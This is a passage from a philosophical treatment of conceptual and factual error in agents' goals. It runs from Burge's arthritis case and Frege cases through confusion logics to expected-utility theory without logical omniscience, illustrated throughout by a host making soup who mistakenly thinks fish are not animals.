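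Burge accepts the ordinary description of this man, that he feared his arthritis had spread. On that description, the man has the concept of arthritis but understands it incompletely. His reaction to the doctor supports this description, because if he had been thinking of some other ailment that can affect thighs, her remark would have had no bearing on his fear, and he would have had no reason to drop it.

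Burge then changes only the patient's surroundings. The patient has the same body, pains and history, and utters the same words, but doctors and dictionaries in his imagined community also apply the word "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. When he says he has arthritis in his thigh, he isn't misusing the word. Burge denies that this patient has any thoughts about arthritis, since it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So two people can be alike in every internal respect and still think different things because the people around them use a word differently.

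The same would be true of hosts. If a country's cooks used "animal" only for land creatures and birds, and its dictionaries defined the word that way, a host there with identical habits would have a different end, and using fish stock would not defeat that end.

The main objection is that the patient has a concept of his own, which covers thighs as well as joints, and that his fear was true by that concept. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that Burge never claimed to prove this impossible. He argued that it would require us to reinterpret what people say on a very large scale. The patient's remark that he has had arthritis for years would no longer express the belief that he has had arthritis for years. Most people apply most words a little differently in borderline cases, so few of them would share a concept, and many who seem to disagree would be talking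 about different things. That seems like too much reinterpretation for a theory of what people ordinarily believe.

Other critics accept that the two patients have different beliefs in the ordinary sense, but hold that psychology needs a further kind of content that the patients share. This is more plausible. To predict what the host will pour into the pot, we need to know only how she sorts ingredients. But to know whether she reached her goal, we also need to know what the goal was, and the ordinary description matters for that.

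A third reply is that the patient has the ordinary concept and makes an ordinary medical mistake. Sawyer reports Åsa Wikforss's argument that researchers might one day find that arthritis affects the ligaments too, and the patient would then have been nearer the truth than his doctor. Sawyer answers that in Burge's story the doctor is right by stipulation, and that some real cases must be like it. She distinguishes two kinds of error, using sofas as her example. A woman who calls overstuffed armchairs sofas has an incomplete grasp of the concept, because she applies it to the wrong things. In a later case of Burge's, a man fully grasps the concept and picks out sofas perfectly, but has a bad theory of them. He comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, and proposes sensible experiments to find out.

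By this test the fourth host's error is conceptual, since she sorts cod into the wrong pile. The test also helps with a complaint by Kent Bach that Rattan (2010) quotes in *Intellect and Concept*. Bach understood how someone could use a *word* she only half understood, but had "no idea" what it would be to think with a half-understood concept, because he couldn't see what understanding a concept involved beyond having it. One answer is that understanding a concept involves applying it correctly across more cases than having it requires. However, sorting can depend on theory. If the host leaves fish out only because a quack has persuaded her that they are a kind of swimming plant, she sorts badly because her theory is bad, and Sawyer's test no longer gives a clear result.

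### Vixens, and what one must accept to have a concept

Some philosophers set a stricter condition, on which anyone who has a concept must accept certain inferences. To have the concept "if", for example, a person must be ready to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A" (modus ponens). In *Debating the A Priori* (Boghossian and Williamson 2020), Boghossian says that the required inferences are those a thinker finds "primitively compelling", a phrase he borrows from Christopher Peacocke. Such inferences strike her as right when she considers them, without help from anything else she believes.

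The view would explain how people can know some things without evidence, and *Epistemic Analyticity* (Boghossian 2003) uses it for this purpose. If nobody can think about vixens without accepting that they are female foxes, it is less mysterious that nobody needs to check. The view would also settle the fourth host's case. If having the concept "animal" required accepting that fish are animals, she would lack the concept, and a soup with no animal in it could not have been her end.

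Timothy Williamson argues that there is no such requirement. His example is Peter, who thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. Peter also believes that there are no vixens, so he rejects "every vixen is a female fox", and even "every vixen is a vixen". His views are odd, but he uses "every" and "vixen" much as everyone else does, and he insists that he means the same thing by them.

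*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of lecture notes on Williamson's argument, adds a simpler case. A man thinks that some immature male foxes are also vixens. Other people can correctly report his opinion by saying that he thinks some vixens are male. That report would be false if he had no concept of a vixen.

One of Williamson's examples is the logician Vann McGee, who published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens. In one, polls before the 1980 American presidential election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that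 if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because Carter was running second. Williamson assumes, with most logicians, that McGee is wrong about modus ponens. Even so, it would be absurd to say that McGee, a distinguished logician, doesn't understand the word "if".

Boghossian has two replies. He can say that Peter still finds "every vixen is a vixen" compelling when he considers it alone, and rejects it only because of his theories. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, objects that nothing in the story shows that Peter has this inclination, so crediting him with it is ad hoc. Boghossian's other reply is that a deviant expert has a different but closely related concept. This has the same problem as the patient's private concept of arthritis, because McGee and his critics would then not be disagreeing about modus ponens.

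Wikforss agrees with Williamson that no single sentence is a test of understanding, but she still thinks that understanding and belief are connected. Williamson himself says that a speaker can make up for being unorthodox at one point by being orthodox at many others. He attributes failures of understanding to too little contact with the people who use the word. Wikforss replies that two people can share a concept without ever having been in contact, so contact can't explain what it is to share one. She thinks that having a concept requires true or at least orthodox beliefs, though no particular belief is essential. This seems the best of the available views. On this view, the fourth host still has the concept "animal", because she is right about dogs, hens and pigs, and knows that bacon and chicken broth come from animals.

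Rattan raises a further difficulty about people who doubt conceptual truths. Suppose that "vixen" and "female fox" express the same concept. Then "every vixen is a vixen" and "every vixen is a female fox" express the same thought, and someone who believes the first while doubting the second both believes and doubts one thing. That looks incoherent, yet a person who is merely unsure whether male cubs are vixens doesn't seem incoherent. Either the concepts differ, or people can't always tell when two of their thoughts are the same. The host doesn't face this problem, because "fish" and "animal" clearly express different concepts, so she can deny that fish are animals without believing and doubting the same thing.

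### Testing Quine's challenge on "fish are animals"

The discussion so far has assumed that conceptual errors can be told apart from factual ones. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, challenged this kind of distinction by denying that anyone had drawn a boundary between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and truths that depend on how the world is. He found that attempts to explain "analytic" relied on the idea of sameness of meaning, which was in turn explained using "analytic". Listing the rules of a language doesn't help, since someone still has to explain what makes a truth on the list a rule of meaning. Quine said he did not know whether "everything green is extended" was analytic. Since he understood "green" and "extended" well enough, he concluded that the trouble lay with "analytic".

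Quine argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When something unexpected happens, a person can restore consistency by changing any of several beliefs. She can keep believing that there are brick houses on Elm Street, whatever she sees there, if she is willing to say she was hallucinating. Some physicists and philosophers have even proposed giving up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. On this view, a person can revise any belief, including one that seems true by definition.

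Grice and Strawson defended the distinction with two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old, which Wikforss retells. If someone says that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe it, but we would if the child explained the theory. If someone says that the child is an adult, and means it literally, we conclude that the speaker doesn't know what one of his words means. "Fish aren't animals" falls somewhere between the two. No experiment comes to mind that would support it, but almost everyone would understand it, since menus and shops separate meat from fish.

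Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all cats were robots controlled from another planet. If the cod in the sea similarly turned out to be machines, some people would say that fish had never been animals, and others would say that there had never been any cod. Someone who thinks that "fish are animals" is true by definition will side with the second group, but the way people now use the words doesn't settle which group is right. Biology has also changed what people count as fish, which once included whales, and Rattan gives "whales are mammals" as a plain example of a truth that one can rationally doubt. On this evidence, Quine's challenge is hard to meet for "fish are animals", even if it is easier for "vixens are female foxes".

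A Quinean can still say that the fourth host and the misinformed host differ in degree. The misinformed host revises one belief and changes her plan for one evening when she learns what is in the tub. When the fourth host learns that fish are animals, she also has to reconsider what she feeds her vegetarian friends, whether the anchovies can stay in the salad dressing, and, if she has a goldfish, how many animals she keeps. More of her beliefs and plans depend on the error, so more of them will go wrong until someone corrects it.

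How much depends on an error doesn't exactly match the traditional distinction between conceptual and factual errors. A man who thinks that some male fox cubs are vixens makes a textbook conceptual error, but nothing in his life depends on it unless he breeds foxes. If he is wrong about who his father is, his error is factual, yet half his plans may depend on it. The number of beliefs and plans that depend on an error therefore matters more to how an agent will fare than whether the error is conceptual or factual.

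### Six kinds of error

Different kinds of conceptual error involve different mistakes and so need different corrections. The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp, as a Quinean would expect.

Sometimes the agent lacks the concept entirely. A guest who can't eat gluten asks a cook to leave out bread, pasta and beer, but doesn't say why, and the cook has never heard of gluten. He leaves out all three but adds soy sauce, which usually contains wheat. Telling him about the wheat wouldn't help until someone explained what the items on the list have in common.

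The fourth host, by contrast, has the concept she needs but misapplies it. This is incomplete understanding, and the patient has the same problem. A sentence from a guest is enough to correct the host, as a sentence from a doctor is enough to correct the patient.

Conflation is treating two things or kinds as one. For example, a baker who thinks baking powder and bicarbonate of soda are the same replaces a tablespoon of baking powder with a tablespoon of bicarbonate, which is several times stronger, and the cake tastes of soap. Splitting is treating one thing or kind as two. For example, a traveller with a fever takes a full dose of paracetamol and then a full dose of acetaminophen, not realising these are two names for one drug. Whether such people are irrational depends partly on the evidence they had, but both need correcting about how many substances there are.

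Sometimes the fault lies in the concept rather than in the agent's grasp of it. A cook believes that one more grain of salt never turns a well-seasoned soup into one that is too salty. He seems to be right about any single grain, but if he kept relying on the principle, he could add grains until the soup was inedible. According to Wikforss, philosophers commonly hold that accepting a principle like this is part of being competent with a vague word, although everyone agrees that the principle is false. Matti Eklund has argued something similar about the word "true", which leads to contradiction when a sentence is about its own untruth. Because understanding an inconsistent concept better doesn't fix it, the agent has to change it or stop relying on it where it fails, as the cook does when he tastes the soup.

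The last kind of misunderstanding is failing to see a consequence of what one believes. Suppose the organiser of a chess evening for nine players announces that each of them will play exactly three games. He understands "nine", "three" and "game" as well as anyone. But no such schedule exists, because nine players with three games each makes 27 places to fill, and every game fills two, so the total would have to be even. He could find his mistake by doing the arithmetic, without new information or a correction about what any word means. Standard decision theory cannot represent this mistake, because it treats agents as logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything their beliefs imply.

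### When the goal is no longer the agent's

Suppose a host says that she wants no animals in her soup, but she thinks "animal" is a brand of stock cube. Nobody would say that she has the goal of an animal-free soup. Somewhere between her case and the fourth host's, a misunderstanding must become too deep for the agent to have the goal that her words suggest. Donald Davidson's 1970s essays on interpretation, such as "Thought and Talk", give an argument about where that point lies. His argument is about belief, and the first premise below extends it to goals.

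1. A person has a goal about animals only if she has beliefs about animals, since she needs some idea of what would count as reaching it.
2. What she believes and what her words mean are things that an interpreter could in principle work out from her speech, her behaviour and her surroundings.
3. The interpreter can't settle her beliefs first and her meanings afterwards, or the reverse. If she says "no animals in here" over a pot of fish stock, she may be wrong about the pot, or wrong about fish, or using "animal" in a way that leaves fish out.
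4. He can therefore make progress only by assuming that most of what she believes is true. Without that assumption, any meaning would fit her words as long as he credited her with strange enough beliefs.
5. The same holds subject by subject. The more mistakes about animals he ascribes to her, the less reason he has to think that animals are what she is mistaken about.
6. So a person who was wrong about nearly everything to do with animals would have no beliefs about them, and no goals about them either.

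Davidson's example was the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they didn't also believe that it was a large, cool body going round a hot star, or anything of the kind, he doubted that they were clearly thinking about the earth.

The second and fifth premises are the most open to doubt. Many philosophers see no reason why the facts about someone's mind should be limited to what an interpreter could discover. Also, a person could be right about most things while being almost entirely wrong about one of them. Those ancients stood on the earth and dug it, and it is natural to say they were thinking about it, however little astronomy they knew.

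Burge's patient suggests a more general reply. His thoughts are about arthritis partly because he defers to others, using their word and letting his doctor correct him. Such deference could allow for much more error than his. Someone who picked up the word "arthritis" from a conversation on a bus and thinks it is a rare lung disease can still wonder whether his aunt has arthritis and set out to ask her.

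But deference to the standard use of a word doesn't always reveal what a person is thinking. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* discusses malapropisms, in which a speaker says one word in place of another that sounds like it. Hearers notice that the remark would be absurd if taken in the standard way, and they use the similarity in sound to work out what the speaker meant. Someone who praises a "derangement of epitaphs" is thinking about an arrangement of epithets, even if she would be happy to be corrected. She already has the right concept and has only attached the wrong word to it, whereas the patient has no other concept that he is using "arthritis" to express.

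It often helps to ask why the agent had the goal. If the fourth host wanted an animal-free soup because a vegetarian was coming to dinner, she meant to keep out whatever vegetarians avoid, including things she hadn't thought of. When she learns about the fish, she will say she has spoiled the soup. If she wanted it because she dislikes the taste of meat, she may say she never meant to exclude fish, and her goal would be better described as a soup with no meat in it. Her reaction is good evidence of what her goal was, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can also change her goal when she learns what it involves.

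The goal itself may be impossible. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent more than twenty years trying to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and a straightedge. He published a solution in 1655. The mathematician John Wallis soon refuted it, but Hobbes went on producing new solutions into old age. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible.

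Hobbes intended to square the circle, not only to *try*, because he announced a solution in print. "Only trying" didn't describe Patty either, who wanted a logician for her department. It seems that people can intend the impossible as long as they don't believe it to be impossible, and Hobbes believed that the circle could be squared. No possible situation would have fulfilled his intention, and none would fulfil the chess organiser's either. Yet they have different goals, since Hobbes draws arcs while the organiser draws up fixtures, so a goal can't be just the set of situations in which the agent would succeed.

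Hobbes's case also tests both theories of how goals survive error. His geometry was unorthodox even in its basic terms, since he took a point to be a body whose size one ignores, where Euclid had said that a point has no parts. A critic could therefore suggest that he was working on a different problem about thicker lines. On Davidson's argument, his goal was still to square the circle, because he had many true beliefs about circles and squares and claimed to have solved the same problem that had defeated the ancients. Deference to experts can't have made this his goal, because Wallis corrected him for two decades and Hobbes refused to give way.

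## Mistaking two things for one, or one thing for two

The cases of Hobbes and the chess organiser suggest that a goal depends partly on how the agent thinks of what she wants. This matters for agents who mistake one thing for two, or two things for one. On some views of thought they contradict themselves, and on others they are only mistaken about the world.

### Oedipus and Jocasta

The standard example of splitting one thing into two is Oedipus, who intends never to marry his mother and intends to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. Let I stand for his intending something, as before, M(*x*) for his marrying *x*, and ¬ for "not". Suppose that the content of a thought is fixed entirely by what it refers to. "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to one woman, *w*, so Oedipus has these attitudes:

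- I(¬M(*w*))
- I(M(*w*))

Oedipus intends to do something and also intends not to do it. People with conflicting intentions can often say in their defence that they didn't believe the two ends were inconsistent, but he can't. He knows that he can't both marry his mother and not marry her. If content is just reference, this is the same as knowing that he can't both marry Jocasta and not marry his mother.

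The logician Gottlob Frege held that content also includes the way in which a person thinks of a thing, and philosophers call examples of splitting "Frege cases" after him. With the two ways of thinking in capitals, Oedipus's attitudes become:

- I(¬M(MY MOTHER))
- I(M(JOCASTA))

These intentions conflict only for someone who believes that Jocasta is his mother. Oedipus doesn't, so his intentions are consistent, and he is wrong only about who she is. That is surely the better description, since he changes course entirely once he finds out.

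Both versions treat "my mother" as a name for one particular woman. If Oedipus instead intends not to marry whoever his mother turns out to be, there is no conflict on either view until he learns who she is.

### Pierre and London

Frege's answer is easy to apply to Oedipus because "Jocasta" and "my mother" plainly differ in meaning. It is harder to apply to Pierre, a man described in Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France, speaking only French, and what he hears about a famous city convinces him that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and concludes that "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that this is the city he heard about in France, and he would still say in French that Londres is pretty.

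A French speaker who sincerely says "Londres est jolie" believes that London is pretty. Pierre says this in French, but in English he says that London is not pretty. David Lewis, in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, quotes Kripke's reason for taking Pierre's English just as seriously, which is that as an English speaker he doesn't differ at all from his neighbours. So Pierre seems to believe both that London is pretty and that it isn't. He may be a leading philosopher, but he could never find the contradiction by reasoning alone, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

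Saying that Pierre has two concepts of London explains his behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether he believes that London is pretty, because "Londres" and "London" are ordinary translations of each other. The puzzle also arises without translation. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* retells Kripke's example of Peter, who hears Paderewski play and decides that he is a great pianist. Peter then hears the Polish prime minister Paderewski at a rally and, thinking that no politician could be a great musician, decides that this Paderewski isn't a great pianist. They are the same man, and Peter uses the same name for him both times.

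McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle extends beyond belief and names. Suppose that a host leaves bonito flakes out of her soup because they are fish, then flavours it with katsuobushi, not realising that this is the Japanese name for the same flakes. She would refuse a packet labelled "bonito flakes" but reach for one labelled "katsuobushi", so there is equally good evidence that she did and did not intend to keep the flakes out. The ordinary way of describing people's goals worked well for the patient with arthritis, but here it gives two conflicting answers. It is safer to report both ways she thinks of the flakes than to insist on one answer.

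### Explaining what Oedipus does

People explain one another's actions by assuming that someone who desires something, and believes she can bring it about, will try to do so, other things being equal. In *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, Aydede and Robbins (2001) explain why Oedipus is a problem for this assumption if content is just reference. On that view, he desired not to marry Jocasta, since she was his mother, and believed he could avoid it, but he married her. They report a general consensus that the assumption is false on this reading, and that psychology therefore needs a finer-grained notion of content than reference.

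The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed in a 1990 essay, distinguishing the content of a belief from its vehicle, the mental symbol that carries the content. Rupert illustrates this in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* with Mary, who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but has never heard that his real name was Samuel Clemens. She can have two symbols for him that have the same content but different effects on what she says and does. Fodor held that rationality depends on the symbols as well as the content, so Oedipus wasn't irrational to court Jocasta, because the symbol in his belief was something like "J is eligible" and not "Mother is eligible".

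In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor added that Frege cases are exceptions of the kind that any science outside basic physics has to allow. To show that he wasn't just excusing awkward cases, he argued that every psychology must treat agents as normally knowing enough, so that learning all the relevant facts wouldn't change what they do. He had three premises:

1. You can't choose one thing over another unless you believe that you would still prefer it if you knew all the facts.
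2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational action as an accident.

Aydede and Robbins reply that people often choose rationally while doubting that they would make the same choice if they knew everything. Suppose a shop sells orange sweets, which contain cholesterol but no mint, and green sweets, which probably contain neither. A customer who is watching his cholesterol also has a mint allergy that could kill him. He sensibly takes an orange sweet, although he thinks he would probably take a green one if he knew all the facts. Aydede and Robbins also point out that rational actions can normally succeed even if some fail. To set Oedipus aside, Fodor needs the stronger claim that every rational action succeeds, which would exclude every failed action from psychology.

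Almotahari and Gray, in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, defend a similar view without Fodor's premises. Ravens are black, other things being equal, and albino ravens don't refute this, because a genetic abnormality interrupts the usual connection. In their example, Frederica wants her neighbour Stefani to be happy and believes that Lady Gaga is unhappy. She doesn't know that Stefani is Lady Gaga, so she doesn't try to cheer anyone up. Her belief and desire are about the same woman, but her mind doesn't connect them in the usual way, so her case doesn't refute the generalization that people act on their beliefs and desires, other things being equal.

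This is a better defence than Fodor's because it doesn't require people to know nearly everything that bears on what they do. But explaining why Frederica leaves the phone alone still requires mentioning her two unconnected ways of thinking of her neighbour. Frege puts these in the content of her thoughts, Fodor in the symbols. Either way, Oedipus acts reasonably given how he thinks of Jocasta, so we can decide whether to blame him without settling that dispute.

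### Fred's ants

Conflation, the opposite error, is harder to describe, because the agent doesn't have a separate way of thinking of each thing. *Confusion* (Camp 2002) is about such people. Its main example is Fred, who owns an ant colony with two large ants, Ant A and Ant B. Fred has seen each many times, but he thinks there is only one large ant, which he calls "Charley".

Fred doesn't believe that Ant A is Ant B, because he can't pick out either ant separately in thought. MacFarlane explains in *The Logic of Confusion* that, for Camp, calling Fred confused means adopting a charitable standard for judging his reasoning, not describing his mind. Camp thinks that if we gave Fred's thoughts about Charley truth values in any of the usual ways, we would have to say that he constantly reasons badly. Charity rules this out, so Camp concludes that these thoughts, even "Charley is an ant", are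 neither true nor false, but that Fred's reasoning can still be valid.

Logicians usually call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Camp needs a different definition, since Fred's premises are never true. He imagines two authorities, Sam and Sal. Sam takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal takes it to mean Ant B. Each of them investigates thoroughly and then says yes or no to Fred's simple sentences, or gives no answer. A sentence gets one of four values:

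- Y if at least one of them says yes and neither says no
- N if at least one of them says no and neither says yes
- ? if neither of them answers
- Y&N if one says yes and the other says no

An argument is valid if its conclusion has a yes whenever every premise has one, and lacks a no whenever every premise lacks one. Camp thinks Fred should want to keep the good advice the authorities give him.

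Camp takes his rules for longer sentences from the logician Nuel Belnap. "P and Q" has a yes if both parts do, and a no if either part does. "P or Q" has a yes if either part does, and a no if both do. "Not" turns each yes into a no and each no into a yes.

Suppose Fred reasons, "Charley is on the leaf. Charley has a torn antenna. So Charley is on the leaf and has a torn antenna." In fact only Ant A is on the leaf, but both ants have a torn antenna.

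| Fred's sentence | Sam, on Ant A | Sal, on Ant B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley is on the leaf | Yes | No | Y&N |
| Charley has a torn antenna | Yes | Yes | Y |
| Charley is on the leaf and has a torn antenna | Not asked | Not asked | Y&N, by the rule for "and" |

Both premises and the conclusion have a yes. The conclusion also has a no, but so does the first premise. The rule for "and" guarantees this result whatever the ants are like, so the argument is valid.

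MacFarlane finds a problem when Ant B alone has the torn antenna. Sam and Sal disagree about both premises, so each premise has the value Y&N, and by the rule the conclusion does too. But neither ant is on the leaf with a torn antenna. If asked about the conclusion, Sam and Sal would both say no, so Fred would be preserving advice that neither of them gave him.

Some arguments that seem good are also invalid in this logic. Fred might reason, "Charley is on the leaf or in the tunnel. He isn't on the leaf. So he is in the tunnel." Suppose that Ant A is on the leaf and Ant B is at the water dish. Both premises are Y&N, but the conclusion is N. The argument is invalid because both premises include a yes and the conclusion doesn't. Anyone who wasn't confused could safely use the same form of argument, and Camp wanted to let Fred reason as other people do.

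MacFarlane also questions why charity should require a new logic. He is colour-blind, and people who know this tell him that his socks don't match without blaming him. We could likewise admit that Fred's arguments are bad and excuse him for giving them. Confusion could also be a state of mind even though it isn't a false belief, just as dyslexia is a fact about how someone's mind works without being a false belief. MacFarlane agrees that Fred's arguments are valid, but thinks the reason is psychological. Fred keeps information from two ants in a single mental file labelled "Charley". He would be equivocating (using one word in two senses) only if he had two files and kept putting information in the wrong one.

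MacFarlane himself proposes that Fred's sentences are true or false only from a perspective. From one perspective "Charley" refers to Ant A, and from the other to Ant B. An argument is valid if it preserves truth from each perspective. This makes the argument about the tunnel valid again and avoids the trouble with "and". MacFarlane admits he still has to explain what it means for a claim to be true from a perspective, and why a confused person should care about it.

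Now suppose that a host has made a tub of vegetable stock, and that her husband has since frozen some fish stock in an identical tub. Whenever she opens the freezer she sees one tub or the other, and she thinks that there is only one. On Saturday she takes out the fish stock and reasons:

1. The tub holds vegetable stock.
2. The stock in this soup came from the tub.
3. So the stock in this soup is vegetable stock.

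On MacFarlane's proposal, this argument is valid, but no perspective makes both premises true. If "the tub" refers to the one she filled, the second premise is false, and if it refers to her husband's, the first is. This account of how her plan fails seems right, since she reasons just as she should and can still be wrong.

Camp would also like to excuse her, but he can't do so using his four values. Written out in full, her argument has a further premise, that either the tub doesn't hold vegetable stock, or the soup's stock came from somewhere else, or the soup's stock is vegetable stock. All three premises have the value Y&N and the conclusion has the value N, so her reasoning is invalid.

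### Whether reflection could reveal the error

MacFarlane assumes that the host has one mental file for the tub. But her memory of making the stock goes back to one tub, and the tub she sees on Saturday is a different one. If she is using two concepts without knowing it, she equivocates after all, and thinking harder won't help her notice.

A principle that Boghossian calls transparency would rule this out. Under this principle, a thinker whose introspection is working normally can tell, by introspection alone, whether two of her current thoughts use the same concept or different ones. Transparency conflicts with Burge's view that a person's concepts depend partly on her surroundings. In one of Boghossian's examples, Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and accepts that all chats have tails. In England he meets a Manx cat and concludes that not all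 cats have tails. On Burge's view, Paul has used one concept twice and contradicted himself, but he can't discover this by reflection.

In the corresponding example of conflation, someone secretly moves another Peter to a planet exactly like Earth, except that its lakes contain "twater", a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. He stays long enough to acquire the local concept alongside his old one. He then reasons, "Whoever floats on water gets wet. Pavarotti once floated on water. So Pavarotti once got wet." He has committed a simple fallacy that he can't detect, because his first premise is about twater and his second, which he remembers from Earth, is about water.

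Boghossian points out that on Burge's view this would also happen to people who drift between communities that use a word differently. A host might have grown up in a country where "animal" doesn't cover fish, and learned there that fish soup has no animal in it. After moving, she learns that her guests will eat any soup with no animal in it, and concludes that they will eat fish soup. Each premise is true given the concept that "animal" expressed where she learned it, but the conclusion is false.

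Boghossian presents the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter can't avoid them by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

He finds the first claim attractive because we want to distinguish people who lack information from people who mishandle the information they have. If someone has to investigate the world to find out that she has contradicted herself, the contradiction doesn't show that she has mishandled her information. Without transparency, we must either call Peter irrational for an error he can't detect or give up the idea that simple logic is part of being rational.

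Someone who accepts transparency will say that the host with two tubs uses one concept throughout, as it seems to her. On this view, her logic is faultless, and her plan fails because she lacks information. Faria (2015), in *Inferential Rationality and Internalistic Scarecrows*, gives a similar account of a man who hears a lecture by an exact double of the philosopher Ernest Sosa and draws conclusions about Sosa. On that account, the man reasons validly from the false premise that the lecturer was Sosa.

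Some people who accept Burge's general view reach the same verdict. Burge himself holds that when Peter reasons from a memory, "water" keeps the reference it had in the memory, much as a pronoun refers back to an earlier noun. Michael Tye once argued that the new concept simply replaces the old one. On either view, Peter's argument concerns one liquid and is valid, though a premise may be false. De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, objects that Peter's argument could then be about either liquid, sound in one case and unsound in the other, and Peter can't tell which argument he is giving.

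Mark Sainsbury and Tye later accepted, for the sake of argument, that Peter commits a fallacy, but they denied that this makes him irrational. They compare him to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and who agrees that Rudolph has four legs, not realising that the last "Rudolph" refers to a man. The listener is blameless if he had good reason to think there was only one Rudolph. The host would also be blameless, although her argument was bad.

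Boghossian asks what makes Peter's assumption reasonable. The assumption can hardly be a belief that his two concepts are the same, since few people have beliefs about concepts, and such a belief would contain further concepts that he might confuse. Sainsbury and Tye reply that Peter only has to *treat* the concepts as the same. But careless people do that too, like the television pundit in Boghossian's example who said that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him.

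The natural answer is that the pundit could have caught his mistake with a moment's thought and Peter couldn't. Boghossian thinks this assumes what is in dispute, that two concepts can differ without the thinker being able to tell. It does, but anyone who already accepts Burge's view because of the arthritis example has independent grounds for that assumption.

Roy Sorensen and Faria give up the claim that Peter is fully rational. On their view, reasoning well depends partly on luck, as some philosophers think acting well does. Faria argues in *Unsafe reasoning* that even the simplest inference has the form it seems to have only if certain facts about the world hold. A thinker may be entitled to presuppose these facts, but she could learn only from experience that they hold. So the host reasons badly because her husband happened to use an identical tub. If there had been only one tub in the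 freezer, the same train of thought would have been a good argument.

Sorensen distinguishes her kind of equivocation from the textbook kind. In a textbook case, someone argues that the end of a thing is its perfection and that death is the end of life, so death is the perfection of life. He could find the two senses of "end" by reflection. In her kind of case, someone says "here it is hot", moves without knowing it, says "here it is humid", and concludes that here it is hot and humid. The fault in his argument comes from outside him. De Sá Pereira doubts that the distinction is sharp. If surroundings help to fix every concept, a traveller could pick up the two senses of "end" in two different communities, and would then be no better placed than Peter.

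He also doubts transparency for reasons unrelated to Burge. Suppose a man sees a yellow cube, and later sees a different cube, exactly like the first, in the same place. It is hard to believe the man could tell by introspection whether he had formed one concept of a particular cube or two such concepts. This is a good reason not to make transparency a condition of being rational.

Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, defends the weaker view that a rational thinker can avoid equivocation by reasoning alone in any normal situation. She can equivocate and still be rational only if her surroundings are very abnormal and she has no evidence that they are. This exception fits Peter, who was moved between planets, better than it fits the host, since two identical tubs in a freezer are not very abnormal.

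In the host's case, what she could have found out matters more. According to de Sá Pereira, Faria, unlike Sorensen, distinguishes excusable from inexcusable ignorance. If the second tub was behind a drawer she had no reason to open, her ignorance is excusable. If her husband told her on Thursday that he was freezing some fish stock, she had a reason to check what was in the tub before pouring it into the soup.

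## Decision theory for agents who miss implications

The organiser who announced an impossible chess schedule was wrong about something that followed from what he already knew. The standard form of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can't describe people like him. Several economists and computer scientists have tried to fix this.

### What the expected utility formula assumes

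The standard theory describes a choice using states, acts and consequences. The states are the situations that might obtain, the acts are the agent's options, and each act has a consequence in each state. The agent gives each state *s* a probability *p*(*s*), and these add up to 1. She also gives each consequence a utility *u*, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act *a* is

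EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*(*s*))

where *a*(*s*) is the consequence of *a* in state *s*, and Σ means adding up the results for all the states. She chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

Using a list of states in the formula means assuming something about how well the agent understands her situation. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) gives the usual definition of a state as a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. In this model, an agent knows whatever is true in every state she considers. Suppose she knows that a soup contains fish and that fish are animals. Both are true in every state she considers, and every state is consistent, so the soup contains an animal in all of them, and she knows that too. The same argument applies to consequences that take a thousand pages to prove, so every agent in the model is logically omniscient.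 An agent who knows the axioms of set theory, for example, knows all its theorems.

Lipman shows how odd the result is with a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit isn't 1, no consistent state has an empty box, so the theory treats the box as a certain $200. But a person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly treat the box as a gamble.

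As Lipman reports, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1975 that anyone who uses states has to accept either that agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything their knowledge implies, or that some states are logically inconsistent. Hintikka called the inconsistent states "impossible possible worlds", because they are impossible but the agent takes them to be possible. Leonard Savage, who gave the standard theory its classic form, suspected that dropping logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

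### The fish soup in numbers

The fourth host, who doesn't count fish as animals, is easy to describe using an impossible state. Suppose she values a soup with no animal in it at 10 and a soup with an animal in it at 0. Fish soup costs 1 to make and leek soup costs 4. She knows the stock is fish. She gives weight *w* to the impossible state in which the fish soup has no animal in it, and weight 1 − *w* to the state in which it does.

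| | Fish soup has an animal in it (weight 1 − *w*) | Fish soup has no animal in it (weight *w*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make fish soup | −1 | 9 | 10*w* − 1 |
| Make leek soup | 6 | 6 | 6 |

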